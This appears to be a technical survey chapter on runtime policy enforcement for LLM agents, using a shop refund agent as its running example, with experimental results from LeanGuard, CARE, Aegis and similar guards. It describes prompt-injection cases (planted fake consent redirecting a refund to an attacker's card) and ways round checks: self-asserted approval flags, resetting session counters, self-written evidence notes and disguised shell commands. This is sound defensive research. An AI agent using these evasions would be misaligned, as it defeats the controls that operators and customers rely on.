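### Which way a label can move the verdict

A label does not have to be reliable to be useful, as long as it cannot make the verdict more lenient. Put the three verdicts in order of strictness:

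allow < ask a person < deny

Let D(l) be the verdict when the agent writes the label l, and D₀ the verdict that the engine would give if it ignored the label. The label can only tighten the decision if

D(l) ≥ D₀ for every value of l

The shop's risk field meets this condition. Without the rule about risk, the other rules would allow the refund on order 12345. The agent can send the refund to a person by writing "high", and if it writes "low", the refund is still allowed. The field customer_approved fails the condition. Without the agent's statement or other evidence of approval, the engine would deny the refund by default, but it allows the refund when the agent writes "true".

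Whether Cline's flag meets the condition depends on what the user would do without it. The flag only adds prompts if the user would otherwise let every command run, but it only removes prompts if the user would otherwise approve every command by hand.

A label that can only tighten may still give too little protection. If the shop counts on a person seeing every dangerous refund, a wrong "low" defeats that plan. It leaves the shop no worse off than it would be without the label, but a policy without the label wasn't good enough in the first place. The shop can fix this by keeping its own risk level for each kind of refund in a record that the agent cannot change:

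risk used by the rules = max(risk in the shop's record, risk stated by the agent)

If the record sets the risk label for refunds above 100 to "high", a person sees all of them, whatever the agent writes. The agent can still raise the label on a smaller refund if something in the conversation looks suspicious. The shop could also get a label from a second model, which would also make errors.

### Checking claims against the server's records

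Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, extend this idea from a risk label to nearly everything an agent states about an action. With each tool call, their agent sends a structured explanation made up of typed claims. Each claim fills a field with a definite form, such as a number, a tool's name or one of a few risk levels, so ordinary software can compare it with a record. Zhu and Wang don't ask for the model's reasoning, since a model can produce a plausible account that has little to do with why it acted.

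The central record is the intent certificate, which the server holds. It lists the kinds of operation the user asked for, the items concerned and any limits. The explanation also refers to certain records by their digests. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a record's contents, so if the digest no longer matches the record, the record has changed.

| The agent's claim | What the server compares it with | Result of a problem |
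|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the request | Intent certificate | Deny |
| Tool | The call, the tool registry and the tools authorized for this request | Deny |
| Expected effect, such as item, amount and destination | The call's arguments and the intent certificate | Deny if they conflict, review if a needed claim is missing |
| Policy rules that apply | Current policy | Deny if the agent names a wrong rule, review if it names none |
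| Risk level | Risk level in the server's tool and policy records | Review if the agent understates it |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Review if the agent reports high uncertainty |
| Untrusted material that the agent has read | The server's record of the current context | Deny if the agent omits it |
| Digests of the intent, policy and arguments | Current digests | Deny if one is out of date, review if one is missing |

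"Review" corresponds to asking a person and produces a draft that cannot take effect until someone approves it. A prose summary may accompany the claims but never affects the verdict. A report of low uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict either, because no record can confirm it.

Each comparison has one of four outcomes. A match counts as allow. A soft problem, such as an understated risk, counts as review because it might be an honest mistake. A hard contradiction counts as deny. If the server has no usable record to compare against, the outcome is unknown, which also counts as review, so a missing record is never treated as a match. The verdict on the whole explanation is the strictest of the individual results, and it is at least review if the server lists the tool as high-risk.

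The strictest verdict also wins when the server combines the explanation with its other checks. Let d₀ be the verdict of ordinary authorization, d_E the verdict on the explanation and d_X the verdict of controls on the effect, such as a trial run. The final verdict is

d* = max(d₀, d_E, d_X)

A short proof shows that the explanation can tighten this result but never loosen it. Without the explanation, the verdict would be b = max(d₀, d_X). With it, the verdict is

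d* = max(b, d_E) ≥ b

The explanation check's verdict, d_E, changes the final verdict, d*, only when it is stricter than b, the verdict without the check, and then it makes d* stricter. A call runs only when d* is allow, which requires b to be allow, so every call that runs with the explanation check would also have run without it. The two authors checked their software on all 27 combinations of three verdicts.

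The proof assumes that the agent's statements affect the decision only through d_E. If the shop kept its old rule, which allows a refund when customer_approved = true, as the ordinary authorization step, the formula would still hold, but the agent could loosen d₀ by writing "true". Adding an explanation check would not by itself prevent that. The shop would also have to remove the agent's assertions from the rules that grant permission and leave them only in the check that can refuse.

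Zhu and Wang also prove that a call with a hard contradiction never runs. This proof requires the stronger assumptions that every action goes through the gate, that the comparisons are sound, and that the server's records are correct and current. When a person approves a draft, the server must also reload its records and repeat the whole decision.

### The refund as a chain of limits

For amounts, the comparison takes the form

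payload ≤ claim ≤ intent

Suppose the customer asked for a refund of the coffee machine's price, and the certificate for order 12345 has a limit of 450. The payload is the set of arguments in the call, here the amount the tool will pay. The claim is the largest amount the agent says it will pay, and the intent is the limit in the certificate.

| Amount in the call | Amount claimed | Limit in the certificate | Result |
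|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 450 | 450 | Passes |
| 500 | 450 | 450 | Deny, because the call exceeds the claim |
| 500 | 500 | 450 | Deny, because the claim exceeds the limit |
| 450 | 45 | 450 | Deny, because the call exceeds the claim |
| 45 | 500 | 450 | Deny, because the claim exceeds the limit |

The shop's original policy permits refunds up to 500, so it would have allowed all five calls if the other fields were in order. In the row where the agent's call and claim are both 500, only the certificate reveals the problem. A refund that passes this comparison may still not go through, because the server may treat every refund as a high-risk action and send it to a person.

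The claim does not make the upper limit any stricter. If the amount is at most the claim and the claim is at most 450, then the amount is at most 450, which the server could have checked directly. The claim can, however, catch an agent that contradicts itself. Suppose the agent decided to refund only a broken lid, worth 45, but put 450 in the call by mistake. A direct check would pass the amount because it is within the certificate's limit, but comparing it with the claim of 45 would reveal the mistake.

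The last row shows the cost. The shop would be happy to pay 45, but the server refuses because the agent claimed too much.

This protection against slips is weaker than two independent checks, because one model writes both the amount and the claim. If the model misreads the complaint, it will probably make the same mistake in both places. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that using the same model to plan and explain can produce correlated failures, and their design does not assume that the two are independent.

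Limits on data work the same way. When an agent exports customer records, the export may contain only fields the agent has claimed, and the agent may claim only fields listed in the certificate. An agent allowed to export only names and postcodes cannot add telephone numbers by mentioning them in its explanation.

### How the claim check performed

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios based on eight tasks, such as creating an expense or exporting records. Each task had one correct version and 16 defective ones. Across all eight tasks, 96 of the defective versions contained hard contradictions and the other 32 had problems that should lead to review. Zhu and Wang ran every scenario through four versions of the check.

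| Version | What it requires | Hard contradictions allowed | Review cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form justification | Any text at all | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Schema only | Fields in the correct form | 57.3% | 15.6% |
| Payload binding | Claims that agree with the call | 36.5% | 15.6% |
| Full profile | Claims and a call that agree with the server's records | 0% | 0% |

The free-form justification stopped nothing. Three of the eight tasks go to review because of their risk, regardless of the justification, and the other five make up 62.5% of the total. A schema caught explanations with missing or malformed fields but accepted false explanations in the right format.

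Payload binding, which compares the agent's explanation with its call, still let through more than a third of the hard contradictions. In one kind of scenario, the call goes beyond what the user asked for and the explanation describes that call accurately. Comparing the explanation with the call cannot reveal this problem because the two agree.

The zero in the last row shows that the program follows its own specification, because the same set of rules determined both the correct answers and the program under test. It is not an estimate of how many attacks the check would stop in the field. An attacker would look for cases that the specification does not cover, and the tests included no attacks that adapt to the check. The code and detailed data are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests.

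A further test placed the check in front of a program that turns calls into drafts. All 48 hard contradictions became drafts with free-form justifications, but none did with the full profile. All 20 cases that should have become drafts still did. The check took at most about a third of a millisecond in 95% of cases, on one lightly loaded machine. The proof relies on repeating the decision after a person gives approval, but the test did not cover this step because no draft was carried out.

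Another test used 12 proposals based on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents. In each proposal, an agent working on a user's banking task pursues an attacker's goal and describes its action truthfully. All four versions stopped all 12 from running immediately, because the server sends these banking actions to review regardless. The full profile denied them outright because they did not fit the user's task, so the claim check saved a reviewer from looking at 12 bad proposals. That could matter if a tired reviewer might have approved one, but the test doesn't show that the simpler versions would have let any attacks through.

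Models must also be able to fill in the form. In July 2026, Zhu and Wang asked four hosted models to write explanations for 12 invented tasks, twice each. The first attempts led to the expected verdict in 71 of 96 cases. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B succeeded every time. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded whenever it responded, but the service failed on 8 of 24 attempts. Nemotron 3 Nano 30B failed on 17 of 24, mostly because its explanations were malformed.

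Feedback didn't help the models, whose total of expected verdicts fell from 71 to 66 after they saw the checker's objections and tried again. Four of the five losses were due to additional service failures at DeepSeek V4 Flash. Among attempts that got a response, the share with the expected verdict barely changed, from 81% (71 of 88) to 79% (66 of 84). An agent that keeps revising its explanation until it passes could waste a lot of time, and an attacker could learn from detailed objections what the checker looks for. The paper recommends giving the model only coarse feedback.

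None of the 64 attempts on calls that the server should deny received an allow verdict. When a model wrote a bad explanation, the usual result was an unnecessary review or refusal. But the prompt had given each model the correct facts from the server and told it to describe the action truthfully. The trial therefore tested whether models can copy facts into a form, not whether they would report them honestly under an attacker's influence. The verdicts also depended on the version of the checker. A newer version, later run on the saved explanations, made 56 verdicts stricter, including nine that had been allow.

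### Where the intent record comes from

The full profile outperformed payload binding because it had the server's records, the most important of which is the intent certificate. Zhu and Wang assume the certificate is correct, and their proofs do not cover the step that turns a user's request into a certificate.

At the shop, that step could be done without the agent. The customer would fill in a refund form and select the order and the item, ordinary software would copy those choices into the certificate, and the customer's click on "submit" would serve as the approval.

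Many customers will write something like "the coffee machine I bought is broken, can you sort this out?", which doesn't say whether they want a refund, a repair or a replacement. If the agent decides, the server compares the agent's claim with the agent's own earlier reading of the same message, so a misreading would appear in both and pass the check. The shop could show the customer the agent's reading and record a click to confirm it, but this would add a step to every request.

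A person reviewing the refund may not notice a bad certificate either. Zhu and Wang warn that when the underlying records are wrong, an explanation that has passed the checks may give reviewers too much confidence.

Even a perfect certificate records only what the customer wants. A customer who paid 45 for a coffee machine can sincerely ask for 450, and a standard customer can ask for the gold limit. The engine can look up the order's price and the customer's tier in the shop's own database.

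## Looking up facts instead of accepting the agent's statements

The shop's records give the order's price and the customer's tier, and the login token identifies the customer. Trusted software can fetch these facts whenever the agent proposes a refund, so the agent doesn't have to state them. Reddy and colleagues used this method with an airline agent, adding gates that each read the booking database before passing or rejecting a call. LeanGuard, a newer system, extends the method to customers' approvals and the history of earlier actions.

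### How LeanGuard reaches a verdict

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. The agent can write ordinary tool calls but not rules, proofs or approval records. LeanGuard intercepts each call before it reaches the tool and treats it as untrusted data. An adapter, which is trusted code written for the particular business, then reads the database and works out the facts that the policy needs.

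In the paper's main example, a customer wants to exchange an item. An attacker uses text planted in a tool's output to claim that the customer has already approved the exchange and to tell the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the agent's call because it has no record of a confirmation and the card is not on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms, and LeanGuard allows a corrected call.

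LeanGuard decides on a context c = (a, o, H). Here a is the proposed call, o is the evidence that the adapter takes from the database, and H is the history of earlier events, which LeanGuard records itself. The rule for admitting a call is

```
D(c) = allow  ⇔  (p1(c) or p2(c) or ...)
                 and r1(c) and r2(c) and ...
                 and not f1(c) and not f2(c) and ...
                 and ErrorFree(c)
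```

where the p's are the permits that apply to the call, the r's are requirements and the f's are prohibitions. At least one permit must hold, every requirement must hold and no prohibition may hold. Requirements can concern the history, for example that the agent has looked up an order before changing it.

The last condition makes LeanGuard fail closed, meaning it refuses when an input is missing or malformed. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to accounts flagged for fraud, but the fraud record fails to load. Software that treated the missing flag as "not flagged" could allow the refund. LeanGuard would deny it because evaluating the rule produced an error.

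Sankar and colleagues give each policy a separate definition in a logic of events over time. Their soundness theorem states that if LeanGuard returns allow, the context satisfies the policy under that definition. The theorem rules out bugs such as a miscalculated time window, whereas Bhattarai and Vu assumed that their policy function was implemented correctly. Lean checks the proofs when the developer builds the policy, so calls don't wait for proof checking.

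The theorem supports a conclusion about the agent's actions under two assumptions:

- **Faithful observation:** the adapter reports the state of the database correctly.
- **Complete mediation:** every consequential tool call passes through LeanGuard.

The agent then cannot cause a change that the policy denies, even if it lies. This still requires the adapter to be correct. The database must also be correct if the operator wants the changes to be acceptable, as well as the verdicts to be consistent with the records.

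### Turning a confirmation into evidence

A database doesn't contain a customer's agreement until someone records it. When an action needs confirmation, LeanGuard's software builds a proposal containing the action, its arguments, the item concerned, a digest of the relevant database state and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation counts only if it matches that proposal and hasn't been revoked or used.

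If a customer confirms a refund of 450 on order 12345, the agent can't use that confirmation to refund 500, refund a different order or pay the 450 twice. If a shop employee refunds part of the order in the meantime, the digest no longer matches, and the customer has to confirm again. Ensuring that the tool then runs exactly the approved call is a separate problem.

LeanGuard also records a reservation before the tool runs. If the payment service stops responding, nobody knows whether the money has moved, so LeanGuard keeps the reservation and does not retry automatically. This avoids a double refund, but a customer whose payment failed has to wait until someone finds out.

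The soundness theorem covers whether an unused confirmation exists, but not how the confirmation was derived from the conversation. In place of a confirmation screen, the experiments used a separate model that read the dialogue and decided whether the simulated customer had agreed. It sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's payment limit. Another model, which graded the runs from the dialogue, flagged problems with the consent for 71 calls that LeanGuard had admitted. The grader may have been wrong in some of these cases. A real button would avoid most of the ambiguity and require only one click from the customer.

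### The refund policy with records

With lookups, the shop's policy could look like this:

```
Before each decision, trusted software fetches
    customer = the account named in the login token
    order    = the order record for order_id
    repaid   = refunds paid or reserved on this order
    total    = refunds paid or reserved for this customer
               in the last 30 days

Unless a rule below matches: DENY

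DENY issue_refund if
    a record is missing or unreadable
    or order.customer is not customer
    or amount <= 0 or amount > 500
    or repaid + amount > order.price
    or total + amount > 1000

ASK A PERSON about issue_refund if
    the shop's risk level or the agent's is "high"

ALLOW issue_refund if
    an unused confirmation from customer
        matches order_id and amount
    and a delivery record or claim form
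        gives an accepted reason
    and (amount <= 100 or customer.tier = "gold")
```

DENY still beats ASK A PERSON, which still beats ALLOW.

| Field | Where the value now comes from | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| order_id | The agent, but the order must belong to the logged-in customer | The agent picks another of the customer's orders. |
| amount | The agent, up to the price paid minus earlier refunds | The agent refunds the whole order when only a part was broken. |
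| customer_tier | The account record | The record is out of date. |
| customer_approved | The customer's own confirmation of this refund | The customer confirms without reading. |
| risk | The shop's record, which the agent can only raise | The shop has set the level too low. |
| reason | The courier's delivery record or the customer's claim form | The customer lies about the damage. |

The agent now has to supply only an order number and an amount, plus a warning about risk if it has one. The revised policy blocks three refunds that the original would have allowed. If a standard customer convinces the agent that they have gold status, no rule permits a refund of 450, because the account record still lists the customer as standard. The price check stops a refund of 450 on an order that cost 45, and the ownership check stops a refund on a stranger's order.

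### Limits that accumulate

The new policy's totals include refunds that are reserved but not yet paid, so the shop must decide what happens to a reservation if the refund fails. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language in which the software deducts from a limit before the tool runs and never restores the amount, even if the tool fails. If an agent may email a report to Alice once and the mail server returns an error, the agent can't try again. This rule prevents a second email when the first one arrived but the server's reply was lost, but it also blocks some legitimate retries.

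The gateway described in *aiAuthZ* (2026) counts only allowed calls toward a customer's limit. If it also counted refused calls, an attacker could use up the limit with requests that the engine would deny anyway. The gateway keeps its counters on a separate machine from the agent and applies them to a whole workspace, so starting a new conversation does not reset them.

Widening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow an illegitimate one. Suppose a policy contains a single-use permission to refund order B, followed by a single-use permission to refund order A, and the engine always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can refund A and then B. If the shop widens the first permission to cover either order, a refund on A uses it up. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't then refund B but can refund A again.

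Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for this problem and tested it on 51 policy changes they had written. It approved all 21 changes that kept every existing task working and none of the 30 that broke a task. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one email to two breaks no existing task but lets the agent send the report twice.

### What LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench

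Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks in retail, airline and telecom customer service. A language model helped draft the 45 rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them. Each model attempted every task three times: once without a guard, once with LeanGuard giving bare refusals, and once with refusals that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

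The unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The researchers could not check consent after the fact, so they may have missed some. About half of the 33 calls broke rules on the order of steps, such as the rule to look up a flight before cancelling it, so not all of them would have harmed a customer. The guarded agents executed no forbidden calls because LeanGuard, by design, runs only the calls it allows.

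| Tasks completed | No guard | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard, rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss of 1.8 points with hints could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the loss in retail looks real. One of the models lost 11.9 points there in a repeat with four random seeds. A possible cause is a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. This rule came up in 158 of the refused calls.

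Hints helped agents recover from refusals. Agents given a hint later met the missing requirement and completed the action 48 times, compared with 34 times after bare refusals. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for small corrections to 252 calls that LeanGuard had refused because of a wrong argument. It found corrections that provably satisfied the policy for 88 of them, and most of these changed the refund's destination to the order's original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so no agent received the corrections.

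Two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, made no statistically significant difference by the same measure. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of unguarded runs, 1.6% with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it measures compliance with LeanGuard's own policy.

A separate test suggests that a gate that reads the database can enforce its rules without blocking much legitimate work. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), such a gate let through no writes that violated its rules in 100 runs of the airline tasks. It also blocked none of the 49 writes in the benchmark's reference solutions when the researchers replayed them.

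### The cost of a deployment that cannot write

DTap tests agents against direct attacks, in which the user makes a harmful request, and indirect attacks, in which an attacker plants the request in material that the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues ran the same five models in seven of DTap's 14 domains, including travel, medicine and finance.

The DTap policy requires an exact grant for everything a call would read or change. A sensitive change also needs a recent confirmation. In the experiment, however, the agents had grants only to read the customer's own records and public data, and they had no way to get a confirmation.

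| | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Telecom only: direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Telecom only: legitimate tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

With LeanGuard, the agents failed 1,918 legitimate tasks that they had completed without it. In 992 of these, all in medicine, LeanGuard had refused to register the patient. Another 810 needed a different change, such as a booking or a trade, that the agent had no permission or approval to make. The success rate on legitimate tasks fell to zero in travel, finance and law. It did not fall in telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require a change to a record.

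These results show that withholding write permission stops many attacks and most useful work. Because this deployment would refuse both good and bad refunds, the results provide little evidence about whether looked-up facts can tell them apart. The τ²-bench agents could make legitimate changes, but that benchmark had no attackers. The percentages also exclude runs without a score, which made up 10% of the unguarded runs and 14% of the guarded ones.

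In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard admitted no call that changed a record. A check on tool calls cannot prevent the harm these attacks did, because the harm was in what the agent wrote to people, such as a false bill amount or a request for passport details under a pretext.

### What AgentCore's rules can read

Amazon's AgentCore Policy gives its rules fewer facts than LeanGuard does. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service reads the tools' definitions to generate the list of fields that a rule may use. Developers can't add other record types, so a Cedar rule can't fetch an order from the shop's database.

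| Policy input | Where it comes from | Can the agent choose the value? |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity, role and other claims | Login token | No |
| Tool | Name in the tool call | Yes |
| Arguments | Tool call | Yes |
| Current time | System clock | No |
| Earlier calls in the session | The gateway's own record | It chose the arguments, but the tools produced the results |

An authentic login token may identify the agent rather than the customer it is serving. In the refund example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, the username in the token is "refund-agent". If every customer's refund request arrived under that name, a rule could confirm that the refund agent was calling but not which customer the request was for. To check that as well, the shop would need a token for each customer.

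Rules about earlier calls use Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example rule that permits a transfer only if a balance lookup returned the destination account within the past hour. The gateway records the lookup's result itself, so the agent can't make up an account number. The shop could fix the 90-day refund rule the same way, by requiring the order number and date in the refund call to match an earlier order lookup. In AWS's example, however, the agent supplies the customer number for the balance lookup, so the rule establishes only that the account belongs to some customer, who may be the wrong one.

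Dogwood can also match an approval to a particular action. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval tool returned "true" for the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. The tool's answer is good evidence if it comes from a person, but if the tool just returned whatever the agent sent it, the approval would still be the agent's statement.

Running totals work within a session, a group of calls that share an identifier. One of AWS's examples adds up the transfers from the past five minutes and refuses any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000. AWS warns that the caller supplies the identifier and can reset the total by changing it. The longest window is 24 hours, so the shop's 30-day limit would need a separate counter.

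Whether an agent can reset its own total depends on the set-up. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that if the agent runs on Amazon's service, a signed token carries the identifier and the agent cannot alter it. A program that calls the gateway directly manages the identifier itself. The shop can also give each customer a fixed identifier, so the total carries over between conversations.

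Developers can write their own code to look up facts that are not in the token, the arguments or the session. AWS's *Types of interceptors* describes a function that runs before the gateway calls a tool and can perform custom authorization. The shop could use this function to check an order's price and owner, but AWS's proofs about Cedar would not cover that code.

### IBM's compiled guards

Someone has to turn a company's written policy into rules and connect each rule to the right records. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, automated much of this work at IBM. Before deployment, a language model finds the policy passages that apply to each tool, writes examples of compliance and violation, and turns those examples into tests. The model then writes guard code and revises it until the code passes the tests or the model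 runs out of attempts. A person can review the results.

When the agent proposes a call, the guard can read three sources:

- the call's arguments, for example to count the passengers in a booking
- company data, through tools that can read but not change it, for example to check that a flight has enough seats
- the conversation, for example to see whether the customer agreed to a cancellation

The data tools play the same role as LeanGuard's adapter. The conversation is weaker evidence because the guard has to interpret free text, whereas LeanGuard's design calls for a separate confirmation.

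On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the automatically generated guards raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%. The share of tasks in which the agent succeeded ten times out of ten rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Every request broke the policy, so the test did not measure how often the guards block legitimate requests.

The generated code also contained errors. Guards produced without human help passed 75% of the researchers' hand-written tests on average, compared with 82% when people had matched the policy passages to the tools. The guards did worse on tests of compliant requests, where faulty code often failed before it returned a verdict.

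A proof that the code is correct doesn't cover where its inputs come from. According to *NOMOS* (2026), the VeriGuard system proves that its policy functions meet their specifications but uses a language model to fill in their arguments at each check.

### Wrong, stale and missing records

Even with lookups, the agent chooses which record to look up. The ownership check limits that choice to the customer's own orders, but a customer may have bought two coffee machines, only one of which is broken, and the agent could choose the wrong order. A confirmation screen that shows the order and the item gives the customer a chance to notice the mistake.

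Records also go out of date. A parcel can arrive an hour after the courier's database listed it as lost, and a refund approved in that hour would be correct according to the record even though the parcel was not lost. LeanGuard's digest can show that the shop's database has changed since the customer confirmed, but it can't detect a missing update from the courier.

An agent that can write to a record can make its own statement look like evidence. If the shop's agent can edit account notes, and a rule accepts a note that says "damage confirmed", the agent can write that note itself and the lookup will return it. The shop therefore needs to know which tools, including other agents' tools, can change each field that a rule reads.

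Outsiders may be able to write to a record too. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a monitor that accepts a recipient's address only from a designated field that the operator relies on, and not from a tool that retrieves text an attacker may have written. If someone tampers with the address in that field, however, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and approve the wrong address.

Some facts aren't in any record, such as whether the coffee machine is broken before the customer returns it. A claim form proves only that the customer reported damage. The shop could inspect returned goods before paying, which is slow, or accept the claim and rely on the limits for each order and each customer to contain its losses. A model could also read the conversation and judge whether the claim is credible. *PolicyGuard*, a verifier that reads the dialogue before each call, takes this approach to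 policy checks in general. *NOMOS* reports that a reimplementation of PolicyGuard increased the average running time by 74%. The verdict also depends, again, on a model's reading of text.

Finally, a lookup helps only if the software can determine what a call would do, because that determines which records it needs to check. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects. Almost half of them, 2,728, were general shell commands.

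## Commands whose text does not show their effect

LeanGuard often could not assess commands for the shell, the program that lets a user or an agent run other programs by typing text. A refund tool does one thing, and its arguments set the details, but a shell tool's argument is a command that is itself a small program. The text of that command may not show what it will do. Database queries, scripts and files that another program will run later raise the same problem.

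The tool runs a command exactly as the agent wrote it, but the command's text may not show what it will do. A limit of 500 on refunds works because the rule writer knows what the tool does with an amount of 450. To limit a command in the same way, the rule writer has to know what the command will do.

### One command, two effects

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, includes the rule `Bash(npm run build)`. Bash is a common shell, and the rule matches only that exact command. The command makes npm, a tool for JavaScript projects, look up the entry "build" in the project's settings file and run whatever it finds there. Two projects could have these entries:

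```
"build": "echo Hello"
"build": "node make-site.js"
```

The same command prints a greeting in one project and, in another, runs a program that could rewrite a whole website. Because the rule checks only the command's text, it returns the same verdict both times.

If only one of these effects is acceptable, the verdict is wrong for one of the projects. The rule could also read the settings file and require its digest to match a version a person has reviewed. But then it must also check `make-site.js` and every program that file loads, and none of them may change between the check and the run.

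Variables, aliases and stored functions can also hide a command's effect. The command `ls $FOLDER` lists whichever folder the variable is set to when the command runs, and an alias can make `ls` run a different command. A database query can call a stored function whose code doesn't appear in the query.

### Text, structure and predicted effect

Checkers examine commands at three levels of depth.

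| What the checker examines | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text, compared with patterns | Whether the command contains or equals a known text | Whether a word is an instruction or part of a quotation |
| Structure, found by parsing the command | Which programs the command names, with which arguments | What those programs do, or which values the shell will fill in |
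| Predicted effect, using knowledge about each program and file | Which files or servers a familiar command could affect | What unfamiliar programs or newly written code will do |

A text pattern for `rm`, the command that deletes files, also matches `echo "rm deletes files"`, which only prints a sentence. Patterns with wildcards can also match commands that have very different effects. According to Anthropic's documentation, `Bash(git * main)` matches both `git checkout main`, which changes the files in the working folder, and `git log --oneline main`, which only displays the project's history.

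Aegis, the scanner described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), applies text patterns to every kind of tool. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including nested ones, and compares it with 22 patterns for dangers such as tampered database queries and requests for password files. It gives more weight to the arguments' contents than to the tool's name, so a harmless name doesn't hide a dangerous argument. If the arguments are too long or too deeply nested to unpack fully, Aegis flags the call as suspicious.

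Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the researchers' own collection and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that used "or" in a condition, as some attacks do. The 48 attacks used documented techniques, which patterns catch best. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, stopping all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may miss new variants.

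Parsing removes some of the confusion between instructions and quoted words. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, splits a chain such as `git add . && npm test` into separate commands and checks each one against the rules. It does this only if the chain consists of plain words joined by simple operators, with no variables or wildcards. *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026), a practitioner's guide, explains that Codex otherwise treats the whole script as a single command. Rules about the individual commands then don't apply, so this is safe only if the policy blocks scripts that Codex cannot split or requires approval to run them.

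Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how much each kind of analysis contributes. Their checker parses a shell command, looks up its program in a hand-made dictionary of what programs do, works out which files the command would read or write, and compares the command with 139 risky patterns. It then adds up the results:

score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

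The version of CARE without a language model blocks every command that scores 0.15 or more. Liu and colleagues tested it on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, switching off one part at a time.

| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% |
| CARE without the dictionary of programs | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| CARE without the file analysis | 52.7% | 1.5% |
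| CARE without the risky patterns | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| CARE without the parsing stage | 73.2% | 1.8% |
| Full CARE | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| Full CARE, blocking from a score of 0.10 | 96.8% | 23.1% |

Knowledge of what programs do and which files they touch made the largest difference, while parsing added little. This may be partly because structure counts for only a tenth of the score.

The last two rows show that the stricter setting catches more dangerous commands but also blocks more safe ones. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1 in 100 commands is dangerous, the usual setting stops 76 of the 100 dangerous commands in every 10,000 and blocks about 180 safe ones. By the same arithmetic, the stricter setting stops 97 and blocks about 2,290, which is about 100 more safe commands blocked for each additional dangerous one stopped.

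CARE did worse on three new sets of commands, where it blocked between 8.9% and 15.9% of the safe ones. Liu and colleagues also had a language model write 600 commands for given attacks and ran them in an isolated environment. Without a guard, 74.8% of the commands ran successfully. The text patterns reduced this to 72.7%, and CARE reduced it to 37.3%.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Improving the dictionary would not produce a perfect checker for arbitrary programs. If a checker could always tell whether a program will delete the shop's order file, it could also be used to tell whether any program P ever finishes. A programmer could write a new program that runs P in a simulator, where P can't touch the file, and then deletes the file if P finishes. The new program deletes the file exactly when P finishes, so checking the new program would determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved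 in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many for a checker to go through.

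A safe checker is still possible under the theorem if it can leave some programs undecided. Suppose it returns "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "cannot tell", and blocks the program in the last two cases. If its analysis is sound, every program it allows is acceptable. But it must also block infinitely many acceptable programs. If it blocked only finitely many, a programmer could list those as exceptions and get a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out. How much this matters depends on whether the agent needs any of the blocked programs.

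Salesforce, a business-software company, takes this approach for some commands in its coding agent, Agentforce Vibes. The user keeps a list of commands that may run without approval. In a chain of commands, every one must be on the list. The shell doesn't change text in single quotes, so it is safe to treat as plain text. But in double quotes, the shell replaces a variable with its value and an embedded command with its output. Agentforce Vibes always asks for approval if double-quoted text contains either of these, and doesn't try to work out what the shell would put there.

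This fails closed, so the user also gets prompts about harmless commands, such as `echo "Hello ${USER}"`, which greets the user by name. Redirecting output to a file or passing it to another program also always needs approval. But the list can't guarantee what every command on it will do. Salesforce's examples include `npm run build`, whose effect depends on the project's settings.

### Disguised commands

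An attacker who can influence a command may also disguise it so that it no longer matches a text rule, and the shell undoes the disguise when it runs the command. Methods include encoding characters, breaking up a word with quotation marks, storing part of a command in a variable, renaming a command, and having one command generate the text of another.

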